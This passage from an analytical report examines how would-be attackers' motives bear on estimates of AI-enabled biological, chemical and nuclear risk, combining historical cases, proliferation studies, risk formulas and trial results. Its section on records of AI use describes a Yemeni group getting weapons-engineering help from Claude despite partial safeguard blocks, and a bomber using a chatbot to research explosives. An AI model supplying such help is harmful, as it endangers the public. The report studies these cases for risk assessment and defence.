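Ability was no easier to judge than motive. Most of the agencies believed that Iraq had bought aluminium tubes to enrich uranium, but the tubes were for artillery rockets. They looked suspicious because Iraq's ruler seemed determined to have a bomb, and they in turn made him seem more determined. The invasion and the civil war that followed killed some 200,000 Iraqi civilians, so a false alarm can do as much harm as an attack.

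The authorities made the opposite mistake with Aum Shinrikyo. Investigators for the US Senate reported in October 1995 that no American agency had considered the cult dangerous before it attacked the Tokyo subway that March. The Japanese police had more evidence. Sarin had killed seven people in Matsumoto in June 1994, but the police first suspected a local man who had called for help. Meanwhile, the cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, was preaching about a coming war and had mentioned sarin in his sermons.

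Aum's motive was easier to observe than its laboratories, but it was not easy to interpret. Many sects expect the end of the world and harm nobody, so an agency that investigated every apocalyptic sect would have found very few weapons.

### What experts expected in 2005

In 2005 US Senator Richard Lugar published a survey of 85 specialists in proliferation and national security. Their answers implied a 50% chance of a CBRN attack within five years and a chance as high as 70% within ten. Righetti places this forecast first in a line of similar exercises.

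Whether the five-year forecast came true depends on what counts as an attack. It came true within two years if the chlorine bombs that al-Qaeda in Iraq began using in 2006 count, but nobody carried out a CBRN attack with mass deaths in those five years. Even with a clear definition, one outcome could not show that a forecast of 50% was wrong.

The nuclear part of the survey is easier to check. The average respondent put the chance of a nuclear attack at about 16% within five years and 29% within ten. None has happened in the 21 years since. Even if the risk had stayed at 29% a decade, there would have been about an even chance of no attack in that time, so the absence of one is only mild evidence that the respondents were too pessimistic.

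Forecasts like these can at least be checked in some way. Righetti quotes a complaint that much writing on terrorism consists of "rather vague and imprecise predictions", which no event could contradict.

Righetti also observes that experts can reach very different answers with similar models. In 2006 Matthew Bunn of Harvard estimated the chance of nuclear terrorism at about 29% over ten years. The political scientist John Mueller listed 20 obstacles a terrorist group would have to overcome. A group with an even chance of overcoming each one would succeed about once in a million attempts, and a group with a one-in-three chance at each would succeed about once in three billion. Mueller's obstacles mostly concern ability, so leaving out motive would not have brought the two estimates much closer.

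### Predicting nuclear programmes

Researchers have much better data on states, and they have tested how far the standard explanations help with prediction. Bell (2016), in *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation*, took 31 variables that earlier studies had considered significant causes of proliferation and examined them with three methods:

- **Extreme bounds analysis** repeats a statistical test with many combinations of other variables, to see whether a result survives.
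- **Cross-validation** fits a model to some of the data and then uses it to predict the rest.
- **Random forests** combine many decision trees, each of which splits the cases into ever smaller groups, and can pick up complicated patterns.

The second method matters most for forecasting. A model can fit past cases closely by capturing their chance features, and it will then predict new cases badly. Only a minority of the 31 variables strongly explained the existing pattern, and even fewer improved predictions. The political scientists Solingen and Malnight (2023) summarize the result in *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies*: the statistical studies predicted little better than an extremely simple model.

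Solingen and Malnight accept most of Bell's findings but attribute them to poor measurement. The usual measures of threat don't capture how leaders perceive it, and total trade is a poor proxy for the political coalitions in Solingen's theory (see Section 5). For example, South Korea's Park Chung-hee adopted an export strategy in 1964, when the country traded very little, so total trade would have misclassified his government. They add that a weak correlation does not prove that a variable has no effect.

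This is a fair defence of the theories, but it helps forecasters less. They need a measure that is available beforehand and that different analysts would score the same way. Solingen also has an interest in the dispute, since the 31 variables did not include the one she prefers, the strength of coalitions that favour open trade.

Kaplow and Gartzke were more hopeful in *Predicting Proliferation* (2016). They used statistical learning methods to build a predictive model, and reported a set of "triggers", conditions under which a country able to build a bomb is most likely to start trying. But the causes of proliferation may change over time. Most studies assume that a given threat or alliance has the same effect in every decade, an assumption Kaplow questioned in *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation* (2024). If the causes of the 1960s no longer apply, forecasters have even fewer relevant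 cases to draw on than the few in the historical record.

New programmes are also so rare that even a good model would mostly give false alarms. In Miller's data, about one country in 400 starts a programme in a given year. Suppose a model flags 80% of these starts and wrongly flags 5% of the other cases (both figures are invented). In 10,000 cases, each covering one country in one year, there would be 25 starts. The model would flag 20 of them and raise about 500 false alarms. About one warning in 26 would be right, which might justify a closer look at a country but would hardly justify a war.

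The motivation models still narrow down which countries deserve attention and suggest what would change a government's mind. They do not support a precise attempt rate for a particular country.

### Attackers who adapt

Some risk analysts object to assigning probabilities to attacks even where data are good. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security assessed the risk of bioterrorism by breaking an attack into a chain of steps, including the terrorists' choices, and giving each a probability. A committee of the US National Research Council criticized this in 2008. Terrorists, unlike earthquakes, respond to defences, so the committee wanted the department to model them as intelligent opponents who choose whatever suits them best.

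Suppose an analyst estimates a 70% chance that a group will use one agent and a 30% chance that it will use another, so the government stockpiles a vaccine against the first. The group now has a reason to prefer the second, so the estimate has become wrong because the government acted on it.

Attackers may also know things that analysts do not. Gerald Brown and Tony Cox argued in a 2011 article that this gap can mislead even unbiased, well-calibrated analysts. For example, analysts might correctly believe that only one weapon design in ten works, and conclude that nine attacks in ten will fail. But a group that attacks only after a successful test will rarely fail. A 2025 memo published by the Stanton Foundation raises a similar concern about nuclear inspections. According to the memo, probabilistic methods are valuable for random events such as natural disasters but possibly ill suited to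 opponents who think.

Barry Ezell and colleagues replied to the critics in 2010 that terrorism analysis was too new to rely on any single method, and that probabilities were still useful alongside models of attackers' decisions. Others have proposed a "semi-quantitative" approach, in which numbers come with a written discussion of what they leave out. Righetti similarly concludes from this debate that analysts should keep their models simple enough for readers to follow, discuss the threat in words, and include a representative range of expert opinion.

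The critics are right about fixed probabilities, but modellers can address much of their objection by letting the attempt rate depend on the defences and the chance of success, as the choice rule in Section 7 does. The objection also applies less to estimates of how many people want an epidemic than to estimates of which weapon or target they choose, because a new vaccine may redirect such people without changing what they want.

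JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, warned in 2009 that nobody can validate a model of rare events that have not yet happened. Analysts can test parts of the ability estimate in a laboratory, but for the attempt rate they depend on incomplete records of people who tried.

### Attempts that never become public

Ricin cases give some idea of how incomplete the public record is. Public sources record about 0.3 cases a year in the United States, while experts' guesses at the true number are above ten a year. If the experts are right, the public record misses more than 95% of cases. Police may stop a plot without announcing it, prosecutors may charge the person with a simpler crime, and many attempts presumably fail without anyone noticing.

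The experts' guesses also deserve some suspicion, because an expert may count hoaxes and people who only collected ingredients for a weapon, while a database includes only cases with evidence of a real attempt.

Righetti's count of known cases gave about 0.01 attempts a year per million people with science degrees. If epidemic weapons had a similar gap, the rate would be 33 times higher, or 0.33, just above the top of Righetti's final range. But ricin is a poor guide to viruses. It is famous and attracts amateurs, so it probably produces many more hidden failures than a project that takes months of laboratory work.

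Nearly all hidden attempts must have failed, since a large attack would be hard to miss. If there were 30 times as many attempts as the records show, each was about a thirtieth as likely to succeed as the records suggest, so the estimate of past risk hardly changes. But the estimate of future risk could change a lot, because people who tried and failed for lack of skill are the ones an AI model could help most.

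### Records of AI use

AI developers now have a record of what people ask for, which earlier researchers lacked. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Six of them involved conventional weapons, with three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen.

The Yemen case went furthest. A group in the north of the country used Anthropic's AI model Claude in place of human software engineers while working on a guided rocket and two longer-range missile projects. Claude's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and went back to Claude within hours to find out why. Anthropic found no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the group had already built simulation tools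 that did not depend on Claude.

The group's intent is fairly clear in this case, because it fired a guided rocket with a warhead, which has few peaceful uses. Its reasons are less clear. If the group worked for the Houthis, the security model would fit it well, because the Houthi movement controls much of northern Yemen and has fought much stronger enemies.

The other five conventional cases look more like ordinary business. One Chinese user was drafting a proposal to win approval for a naval weapon, another was building software to plan attacks on air defences, and a third edited intelligence briefings. In Russia, a freelance team that also did civilian work was developing attack drones, and a procurement manager was looking for foreign parts. These people apparently wanted contracts, pay or promotion, so an analyst who looked only at their motives would miss that their customers, who were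 governments, wanted the weapons.

Anthropic also describes five cases of biological research that could support weapons development. Two involved work that might make a virus more dangerous, one was a grant application to study poxviruses, and two involved venoms or toxins. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm, and it withholds their names and countries.

The signs of purpose in these cases conflict. In one, the applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military institute, and the same research might have helped to produce a vaccine. In another, a researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions of a toxin and some viral proteins vague in progress reports. The researcher could have been hiding a weapons project or protecting unpublished results. The venom project had a stated medical aim but could still have produced harmful compounds.

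Some users may not know the purpose of their work either. Anthropic points to the Soviet biological programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive science. It also argues that a user who openly states a wish to harm people is often not very sophisticated, because a more capable one would hide it. If so, the people whose motives are easiest to identify are disproportionately the least dangerous. The company concludes that it cannot reliably identify intent in such highly technical fields, and recommends checking who users are and where they work.

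Research that could be misused is easily mistaken for an attempt to misuse it. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* reported that scientists had used Anthropic's models "to develop biological weapons", which goes well beyond what the company had written.

OpenAI has published comparable reports since 2024. In October 2025 it said it had disrupted more than 40 networks in total. Its examples were mainly of propaganda, fraud, hacking and surveillance, with little about weapons.

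The 2025 Palm Springs bombing is more informative about lone attackers. On 17 May, Guy Edward Bartkus set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in California, killing himself and injuring four other people. He opposed bringing new people into the world. The FBI said he had used an AI chat program to look up information about explosives. Prosecutors accused a man who shared his views of supplying him with chemicals.

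Bartkus's beliefs were close to those in Righetti's estimate of how many people might want an epidemic, but he chose to bomb a single building. His case supports the view in Section 7 that most attackers will use AI to improve familiar weapons, though it is only one case and others with his beliefs might behave differently.

### Who is missing from the records

Developers can record only the people who use their own services, which excludes anyone running a downloaded model, and they can report only the people they catch. A separate Anthropic study of cyber misuse draws on 832 accounts that the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026. The sample is large, but it includes only hackers who were caught, and nobody knows how they differ from those who were not.

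The choice of cases adds a further bias. Anthropic describes the September cases as its most notable and novel ones rather than typical misuse, so they are not a sound basis for calculating a rate. Location also influenced which users Anthropic noticed. It banned the accounts in the two toxin and venom cases for using Claude from countries where the company does not offer it. A scientist doing identical work in a permitted country might not have stood out from other customers.

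One part of the report does give a rough denominator. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it regards as adversarial and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, even though the users were chosen for their connection to such institutions.

People also ask about poisons without attempting to harm anyone, as novelists, students and worried parents do. Righetti defines an attempt as requiring both intention and effort, and effort is much easier to see in a log than intention. In one of Anthropic's virus cases, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. That would easily pass a test of persistence, but Anthropic does not say that the researcher meant to hurt anyone.

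False alarms are a far worse problem here than they were for states. Suppose 100 million people use a model and one in 100 million tries to start an epidemic each year, which is Righetti's rate for people without a science degree. A filter that wrongly flags one innocent user in 10,000 would flag 10,000 people along with the one who tried. Investigators could narrow the list, but the raw number of flags would be almost useless for estimating the attempt rate.

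Changes over time could be more useful than totals. If serious requests for help with biological weapons tripled after a widely reported laboratory trial, that would be some of the first direct evidence of induced demand from AI. The company would have to keep its filter and definitions the same throughout, which is difficult because it has good reason to improve them.

### What the security services add

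Intelligence agencies can fill some of these gaps, since they can follow a suspect who never uses a monitored model. On 13 October 2026 Ken McCallum, the head of the British security service MI5, said the agency had caught potential attackers using AI to try to improve their reconnaissance and methods, according to Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026). His greatest concern about AI misuse was that terrorists might develop biological weapons or even create new pathogens. CNA's headline on the subject was *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons* (2026).

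EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports that the outcome McCallum feared had not yet occurred. MI5's concern is therefore mainly about how bad such an attack could be, and these accounts give no figure for how many people want to carry one out. Outsiders also cannot check MI5's judgement, and the Iraq case is a reason to want such a check.

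Developers may be able to judge a user's motives better by sharing information with governments. MI5 set up an AI Threat Assessment Centre in 2026 that draws on other agencies, including the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests AI models. Anthropic shares some of its findings with governments. A company can see what an anonymous user does over several weeks, and an agency may know who that person is and what they have said to friends. Together they could sometimes distinguish a vaccine researcher from a would-be attacker when neither could do so alone. But nearly everyone a filter flags will be innocent, so such cooperation would mostly reduce the privacy of people who pose no threat.

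Researchers outside government can make their expectations easier to check. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a major cyber, biological or chemical attack. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first one may happen. These improve on vague warnings, and they commit the researchers before the event. But no one can score them until an attack has happened. To learn about the attempt rate sooner, researchers would need to predict more frequent events, such as arrests for plots in which the suspect had asked an AI model for help with a biological weapon.

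## A risk estimate that includes motive

An analyst who knows the attempt rate only roughly can still put it into a formula and see which conclusions depend on it and which do not. For example, if AI makes an attack easier, the analyst can sometimes work out how many times larger the risk becomes without knowing how many people want to attack.

### The formula

For one type of actor, such as people with a doctorate in biology, the expected number of deaths in a year is

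N × T × O × R × E × D

These are the six quantities of Righetti's model from Section 2: the number of people of that type (N), technical success in the laboratory (T), operational success outside it (O), the attempt rate (R), escalation into an epidemic (E) and the average number of deaths if that happens (D). The total risk is the sum of this product over all types of actor. Each chance is conditional on success at the earlier steps. For example, Righetti puts operational success at about 20% for novices in general, but higher for those who could succeed in the laboratory, because they are probably unusually able or persistent.

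*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) combines N and R into one number, the yearly number of attempts. It multiplies this by the chance of success and the harm per success, then adds up the different routes to harm. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) keeps the number of attackers separate from the number of attacks each one launches in a year, and lets AI change both. Separate terms are more useful for studying motive because AI can greatly increase the number of people who could attack without increasing attempts proportionally, and a single count of attempts would hide the difference.

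The numbers are hard to estimate with either approach. The nine cybersecurity experts whom Murray and colleagues consulted disagreed much more about how AI would change quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about how it would change the chance of success, partly because a probability cannot exceed 1. Attempts to start an epidemic are rarer than cyberattacks, so estimates of R for epidemics should be even less certain. Anterola and colleagues found the evidence on biological attacks too limited to support a numerical threshold.

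### Righetti's numbers, recalculated

The table below multiplies the central values in Righetti's summary table. These match the values in Section 2, except that operational success is 67% for biologists and 33% for everyone else. Righetti labels the operational success row as the share who "would still be caught or stopped", but the accompanying text defines it as a success rate, and the calculation follows that definition.

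| | Biology PhDs | STEM bachelors | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable people without AI | 20,100 | 66,000 | 66,000 | 152,100 |
| Capable people with AI | 40,200 | 726,000 | 660,000 | 1,426,200 |
| Yearly epidemic risk without AI | 0.12% | 0.04% | 0.01% | 0.17% |
| Risk with AI, same attempt rates | 0.24% | 0.44% | 0.13% | 0.81% |
| Risk with AI, Righetti's higher attempt rates | 0.24% | 0.87% | 0.26% | 1.38% |

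For biologists without AI, 150,000 people × 20% × 67% gives 20,100 who could carry out an attack. Multiplying by an attempt rate of 0.3 per million and a 20% chance of escalation gives a risk of 0.12% a year.

These totals are recalculated, and Righetti's own simulations give 0.15% without AI and 1.05% with it. Much of the difference arises because Righetti's more detailed tables use 65% and 26% for operational success. With those values, the same multiplication gives 0.16% and 1.13%. How the mislabelled row is read matters more. If 67% and 33% were failure rates, the risk without AI would still be 0.17%, but the risk with AI would be 2.4%.

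The estimates differ more in expected deaths than in probability. At 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, a yearly risk of 0.17% means about 4,300 expected deaths a year, roughly twice Righetti's figure of 2,000. Righetti's figure appears to be the median of the simulations. The average is higher because a few simulated pandemics are enormous.

### When the attempt rate cancels

Suppose that every type of actor has the same attempt rate and that AI does not change it. R then multiplies every term in the sum, both with AI and without it, so it cancels when an analyst divides one risk by the other:

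risk with AI ÷ risk without AI = Σ(N × T′ × O′ × E × D) ÷ Σ(N × T × O × E × D)

Here Σ means the sum over all types, and T′ and O′ are the chances of success with AI. In Righetti's model, E and D are the same for every type, so they cancel as well. That leaves the number of people capable with AI divided by the number capable without it, which is 9.4. The result would be the same whether one person in a million tried each year or one in a billion.

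This result partly justifies leaving motive out, because under these assumptions a developer could use ability alone to estimate how many times more dangerous a model makes the world.

The absolute risk still depends on R. Righetti estimates that AI would add 12,000 expected deaths a year, with the harm valued at about $100 billion, and judges that this would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of deaths or injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If all the attempt rates were ten times lower, AI would add 1,200 expected deaths a year and about $10 billion in harm. AI would still multiply the risk by the same factor, but the added harm would be much harder to call severe. Anyone deciding how much to spend on safeguards needs the absolute figure, which requires an estimate of motive.

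### When it does not cancel

**Attempt rates differ between types of actor, which affects how much AI raises the total risk.** The growth in total risk is an average of the growth for each type, weighted by that type's share of the risk before AI. In Righetti's scenario, AI only doubles biologists' chance of technical success but raises that of the other two types ten- or elevenfold. If all three types had the same attempt rate, biologists would account for only 13% of the risk before AI, and the total would grow 9.4-fold. But Righetti assumes that biologists try much more often, which gives them 70% of the risk before AI. Because AI helps them least, the total grows only 4.7-fold.

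Differences in damage have the same effect. Righetti uses one value of E and one of D for everyone, but several reviewers expected a biologist's attack to be deadlier. If epidemics started by biologists killed ten times as many people on average and attempt rates stayed fixed, expected deaths would grow only 2.4-fold.

**The attempt rate rises with capability.** Section 7 covered why this might happen. The formula multiplies each type's growth by the increase in its own attempt rate. Righetti doubles the rate for the two less expert types, which raises the growth in total risk from 4.7-fold to 7.9-fold. Doubling the biologists' rate too would raise it to 9.3-fold.

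Three of Righetti's eleven reviewers considered raising the attempt rates but decided not to, one of them calling the change "too speculative". Another reviewer thought the rates would rise for every type, perhaps most for people with STEM bachelor's degrees. Keeping the rates fixed is also a guess. It assumes that better odds of success would not attract more people, and that AI would not draw would-be attackers towards conventional weapons instead. If a shift to conventional weapons halved the rates for the two less expert types, total risk would grow only threefold.

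**The attempt rate is correlated with skill inside a type.** Biologists differ from one another, and so do people with any other degree. For each type, the formula multiplies the average chance of success by the average attempt rate. What it needs is the average of the two multiplied person by person, and these are equal only if skill and motive are unrelated:

average of (T × R) = average T × average R + covariance of T and R

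The covariance is positive if skilled people are more likely than others to attempt an attack, and negative if they are less likely. The effect can be large, as the next table shows. It uses Righetti's figures for people with STEM bachelor's degrees, of whom 1% could succeed today and 11% could with AI. The attempt rates for the capable 1% are invented, but the average attempt rate for the whole group is 0.03 per million in every case, and the table assumes that AI doesn't change anyone's motives.

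| Attempt rate of the capable 1%, per million | Attempt rate of the other 99%, per million | Group's yearly risk without AI | Group's yearly risk with AI | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.027 | 0.40% | 0.76% | 1.9-fold |
| 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04% | 0.44% | 11-fold |
| 0.003 | 0.030 | 0.004% | 0.40% | about 100-fold |

In the bottom row, skilled people rarely want to attack, and AI removes the protection this used to give. This is the situation Amodei fears (see Section 6). In the top row, the people most likely to try could already succeed, so AI adds much less risk. A laboratory trial would show the same rise from 1% to 11% in every row.

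The risks with AI differ much less from each other than the risks without it. As skill becomes common, it matters less who had it before. If AI made everyone capable, the covariance would be zero and only the average attempt rate would matter.

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. Persistence is one reason to expect a positive covariance, since a determined person is more likely both to start and to keep going until they succeed. Righetti estimates that 32% of people who put in one month of effort would continue for three months and 8% for a year. The median answers in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey imply that, among people with STEM bachelor's degrees, 63% of the successes would come from those who worked for at least a year.

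The term for technical success therefore already includes part of motive. If AI cut the necessary work from a year to three months, four times as many of the people who start would last long enough to finish, even with R unchanged. Righetti makes the convenient assumption that all types are equally persistent, but someone who believes that humanity must die may well work longer than someone who is angry with an employer.

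Righetti does allow for a similar correlation between technical and operational success. The people AI makes newly capable would on average be less talented than those who could already succeed, so a larger share of them should fail at the practical steps. Righetti leaves O unchanged, assuming that AI's help with planning offsets this. The newcomers could also differ in motive, but the model doesn't account for that. One of Righetti's reviewers found technical and operational success "too intertwined" to separate, and another pointed out that a good scientist may be terrible at secrecy.

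The cyber model of Anterola and colleagues cannot show such effects, because its chance of success at each stage does not depend on the attacker's skill and it leaves out correlation between stages. Analysts can reduce the problem by dividing actors into narrower types, for example by persistence as well as education. A correlation within one type then becomes a difference between two types, which the formula handles correctly. However, each new type needs its own attempt rate, and there is already little evidence for the rates of three types.

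### Attempt rates ten times higher or lower

Righetti's 90% intervals for biologists and for people with STEM bachelor's degrees extend tenfold in each direction. The table shows the recalculated risk across that range, with the growth caused by AI in brackets.

| Attempt rates | Risk without AI | With AI, rates unchanged by AI | With AI, Righetti's increases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti's central values | 0.17% | 0.81% (4.7-fold) | 1.38% (7.9-fold) |
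| All ten times lower | 0.017% | 0.081% (4.7-fold) | 0.14% (7.9-fold) |
| All ten times higher | 1.7% | 8.1% (4.7-fold) | 13.8% (7.9-fold) |
| Only biologists' ten times lower | 0.06% | 0.59% (9.1-fold) | 1.16% (18-fold) |
| Only biologists' ten times higher | 1.26% | 2.98% (2.4-fold) | 3.55% (2.8-fold) |

(These percentages are strictly the expected number of epidemics per year. For small values this is almost the same as the chance of at least one, but 13.8% corresponds to a chance of about 12.9%.)

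When all the rates change together, the risk varies a hundredfold but its growth stays the same. When only the biologists' rate changes, the growth varies nearly fourfold at fixed attempt rates. An error shared by all types of actor therefore does not affect the comparison with and without AI, but an error about one type does. Unrecorded attempts could produce either kind of error. The growth figure still holds if police records miss 95% of attempts by every type, but not if they miss a larger share of attempts by amateurs than by scientists.

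Righetti's disputed assumption that biologists try ten times as often as people with STEM bachelor's degrees (see Section 2) therefore deserves at least as much attention as the overall level of the rates.

The width of the range also affects the average. If the attempt rate for people with STEM bachelor's degrees lies between 0.003 and 0.3 per million with 90% probability, and follows the skewed lognormal curve that Righetti generally uses, its median is 0.03 but its average is about 0.08, because very high rates are possible. Expected deaths depend on the average, so an analyst who uses the median will underestimate them by a factor of almost three.

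### Which motives affect which terms

Under each motivation model, certain conditions should raise or lower particular terms in the formula. For a state, starting a weapons programme is the equivalent of an attempt.

| Actor | Motivation model | Term it affects most | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| State with a strong enemy and no ally it trusts | Security | Chance of starting a programme | Threatened states without a protector have more often sought nuclear weapons |
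| State that its rivals could attack | Security | Operational success | Rivals have bombed nuclear facilities before a weapon was ready |
| State seeking status | Prestige | Chance of starting a nuclear programme | Status needs an audience, and governments have to hide biological weapons |
| State that depends on trade and allies | Norms | Chance of using the weapon | It has much to lose by breaking a taboo |
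| Personalist dictatorship | Domestic politics | Chance of starting a nuclear programme | Few people around the ruler can object |
| Armed group defending territory | Security | Attempt rate for chemical weapons | The Islamic State used them much as a weak army would |
| Armed group that needs supporters | Ideology | Escalation | It has reason to avoid a disease that could spread to its own side |
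| Apocalyptic cult | Ideology | Attempt rate | Mass death can be part of its aim |
| Lone attacker who wants humanity to die | Ideology | Attempt rate and persistence | Guns and bombs cannot achieve the aim |
| Lone attacker seeking fame | Prestige | Attempt rate | A strange weapon attracts attention, although a gun brings it sooner |

Statistical studies support the rows on threatened states and dictatorships, but only for nuclear weapons. Most of the other rows are based on a few cases. People with a private grudge, who make up most of the lone users in START's data, do not fit any of the four models well. They probably need a separate type, with a very low rate of attempts to cause an epidemic.

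Several motives affect terms other than R. Two armed groups might be equally likely to seek a biological weapon, but if one insists on a poison that cannot spread, its chance of starting an epidemic is zero. An analyst who counted motive only in the attempt rate would treat the two groups as equally dangerous.

For armed groups, N should count organisations instead of people. The rare group that combines money, scientists and a wish to kill on a huge scale should be a separate type. Righetti cites an estimate that Aum Shinrikyo spent about $60 million, adjusted for inflation, on weapons of mass destruction.

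### States

For states, N × R gives way to a yearly chance, P, that each one starts a programme. Expected deaths from new state programmes are then the sum, over all states, of

P × T × O × U × D

T is the chance that the state could build the weapon, and O is the chance that nobody stops it first. U is the chance that the state eventually uses the weapon or loses control of it, and D is the average number of deaths if that happens. States that already have a programme need a separate calculation that leaves out P.

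By Righetti's definition, a lone attacker who tries to start an epidemic intends to release the virus. But a state may build a weapon and never use it, as South Africa did with its six nuclear bombs. Motive therefore affects both P and U, sometimes in opposite directions. For example, a government may start a weapons programme because it fears an enemy, then not use the weapon because it fears that enemy's retaliation.

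If the security model is right, P should differ from state to state. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that ten badly threatened states each have a 1% chance of starting a programme in a given year and 190 others each have a 0.05% chance. Together they would start about one programme every five years. If AI doubled the chance for the threatened states only, the total would rise by about half. Doubling it for only the others would raise the total almost as much, because there are so many of them. An analyst would therefore need to know which states become more likely to start a programme when the technology gets easier, as well as which ones feel threatened.

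Insurers use a similar calculation for rare disasters. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic version, in which events occur at a constant average rate and each causes a loss of random size. A constant rate is a poor fit for state weapons programmes, because if the United States withdrew its protection from several allies at once, the chance of a new programme would rise in all of them.

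Most of the inputs for biological weapons are lacking:

- **The chance of starting.** Miller's nuclear data give about one start per 400 countries per year. At that rate there should have been about ten new nuclear programmes between 1986 and 2009, but the lists that Way and Weeks used contain none. The nuclear rate was evidently not constant, and there is little reason to think it applies to biological weapons.
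- **The effect of AI on that chance.** Fuhrmann's work on civilian nuclear aid suggests that easier technology can raise demand, but it gives no factor that an analyst could transfer to AI.
- **Technical and operational success.** Righetti cites a 2016 assessment by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific that states often already have the ability to make dangerous viruses. Money need not stop them either. Righetti also cites estimates that South Africa spent about $30 million on its biological programme and Iraq about $80 million, against $35 billion for the Soviet Union. Where T is already high, AI cannot multiply it by much. Most of AI's effect would then come through P, through the speed of the work, or through a deadlier weapon.
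- **The chance of use or accident.** Most known programmes never caused an epidemic, but the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk shows that a state can kill people with a weapon it has not decided to use.
- **Damage.** It depends on whether the state chooses a contagious disease, and a government with a population to protect has reason not to.

Guessing all five would produce a total, but its size would mostly reflect the guesses. An analyst can still compare states without knowing the exact value of P, because a country that loses its protector has a higher P than before.

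## How capability evaluations would change

An AI model's capabilities do not depend on why someone uses it. A model that can find the mistake in a failed laboratory procedure can do so for a medical student or a terrorist, unless the developer checks who its users are. Developers therefore do not need a theory of motive to run their most common tests, in which the model answers expert questions or works through a task without human help. They also should not loosen a capability threshold because few people currently seem to want weapons of mass destruction.

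This is especially true of models that anyone can download. A company that runs its model as an online service can tighten the safeguards when the threat changes, but Zhang points out that a company can't recall a model it has released for download or see how people use it. Zhang cites an estimate that downloadable models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. An ability that only a few companies control today could therefore soon be available to anyone, and it would remain available if a war or a new cult gave someone a reason to use it.

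Motive matters more in trials with human participants, because researchers have to decide whom to recruit, what to ask of them and when to stop.

### Which weapons to test

The main public trials with human participants concern biology, and many of their tasks involve viruses. This focus is sensible because an epidemic could kill millions, but most people who have sought weapons of mass destruction were not trying to cause one. Most of the attacks in START's records used chemicals, and the recent biological ones involved toxins rather than viruses (see Section 6).

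Developers could also test how much a model helps with the weapons that motivated people are most likely to choose, using harmless stand-ins as they do for viruses. These tests should not replace the ones on viruses. The attacks in START's records killed about 16 people a year. If AI tripled that toll, it would add 32 deaths a year. Righetti estimates that AI could add 12,000 expected deaths a year through epidemics. Even if that estimate were a hundred times too high, epidemics would still add more deaths.

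The main benefit of testing the more common weapons is that analysts can check the tests against real events. START recorded about eight attacks or attempts a year on average, though fewer recently, so analysts could learn within several years whether attempts increased after a model did well in the tests. They may never be able to check a test for epidemics this way. Researchers also need to know how much AI helps with conventional weapons if they want to predict whether attackers will switch (see Section 7).

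More tests would require money and laboratory time. A published list of the weapons that testers think attackers would find most attractive might also give someone ideas, as Western warnings once did for al-Qaeda, so developers should share such a list only with governments.

### How long people keep trying

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public laboratory trial so far, the one with 153 novices mentioned in Section 6. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) The non-profit Active Site ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. It recruited people with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet without AI. The other could use both the internet and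 the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters switched off.

The participants worked alone, without instruction, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The main measure was whether they completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

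So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers calculated that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. AI may have helped a little. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, against 55% of the others, and a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of the 22 steps tracked. A later analysis of all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models tested are also well over a year old.

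The result surprised most forecasters. Before it came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group would finish. The virologists' forecasts were furthest off, at 40% and 30%.

After learning the results, respondents lowered their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 only from 0.3% to 0.2%. For a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the others succeeded, they raised their estimate only to 0.7%. They may have been allowing for motive, or for accidents and other factors that a trial of novices leaves out, but Parry and colleagues do not separate these reasons.

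Most of the trial's participants were undergraduates, and half came from the biological sciences, so their ability roughly matched that of the less expert people in Righetti's model. Their persistence was more like that of employees. Active Site paid them by the hour, with a bonus at the end, and they attended 37 of the 39 sessions on average. They could not study between sessions or ask anyone for help. Their 156 hours come to about a month of full-time work, which is the least effort that Righetti counts as an attempt, so the trial shows what people might achieve if they gave up as soon as they reached that minimum.

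In the forecasts that Righetti used, the median respondent gave someone with a STEM bachelor's degree a 0.8% chance of making a virus after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after twelve. After allowing for people who would give up, Righetti calculates that 85% of novices' success would come from those who work for at least six months, though nobody has observed this.

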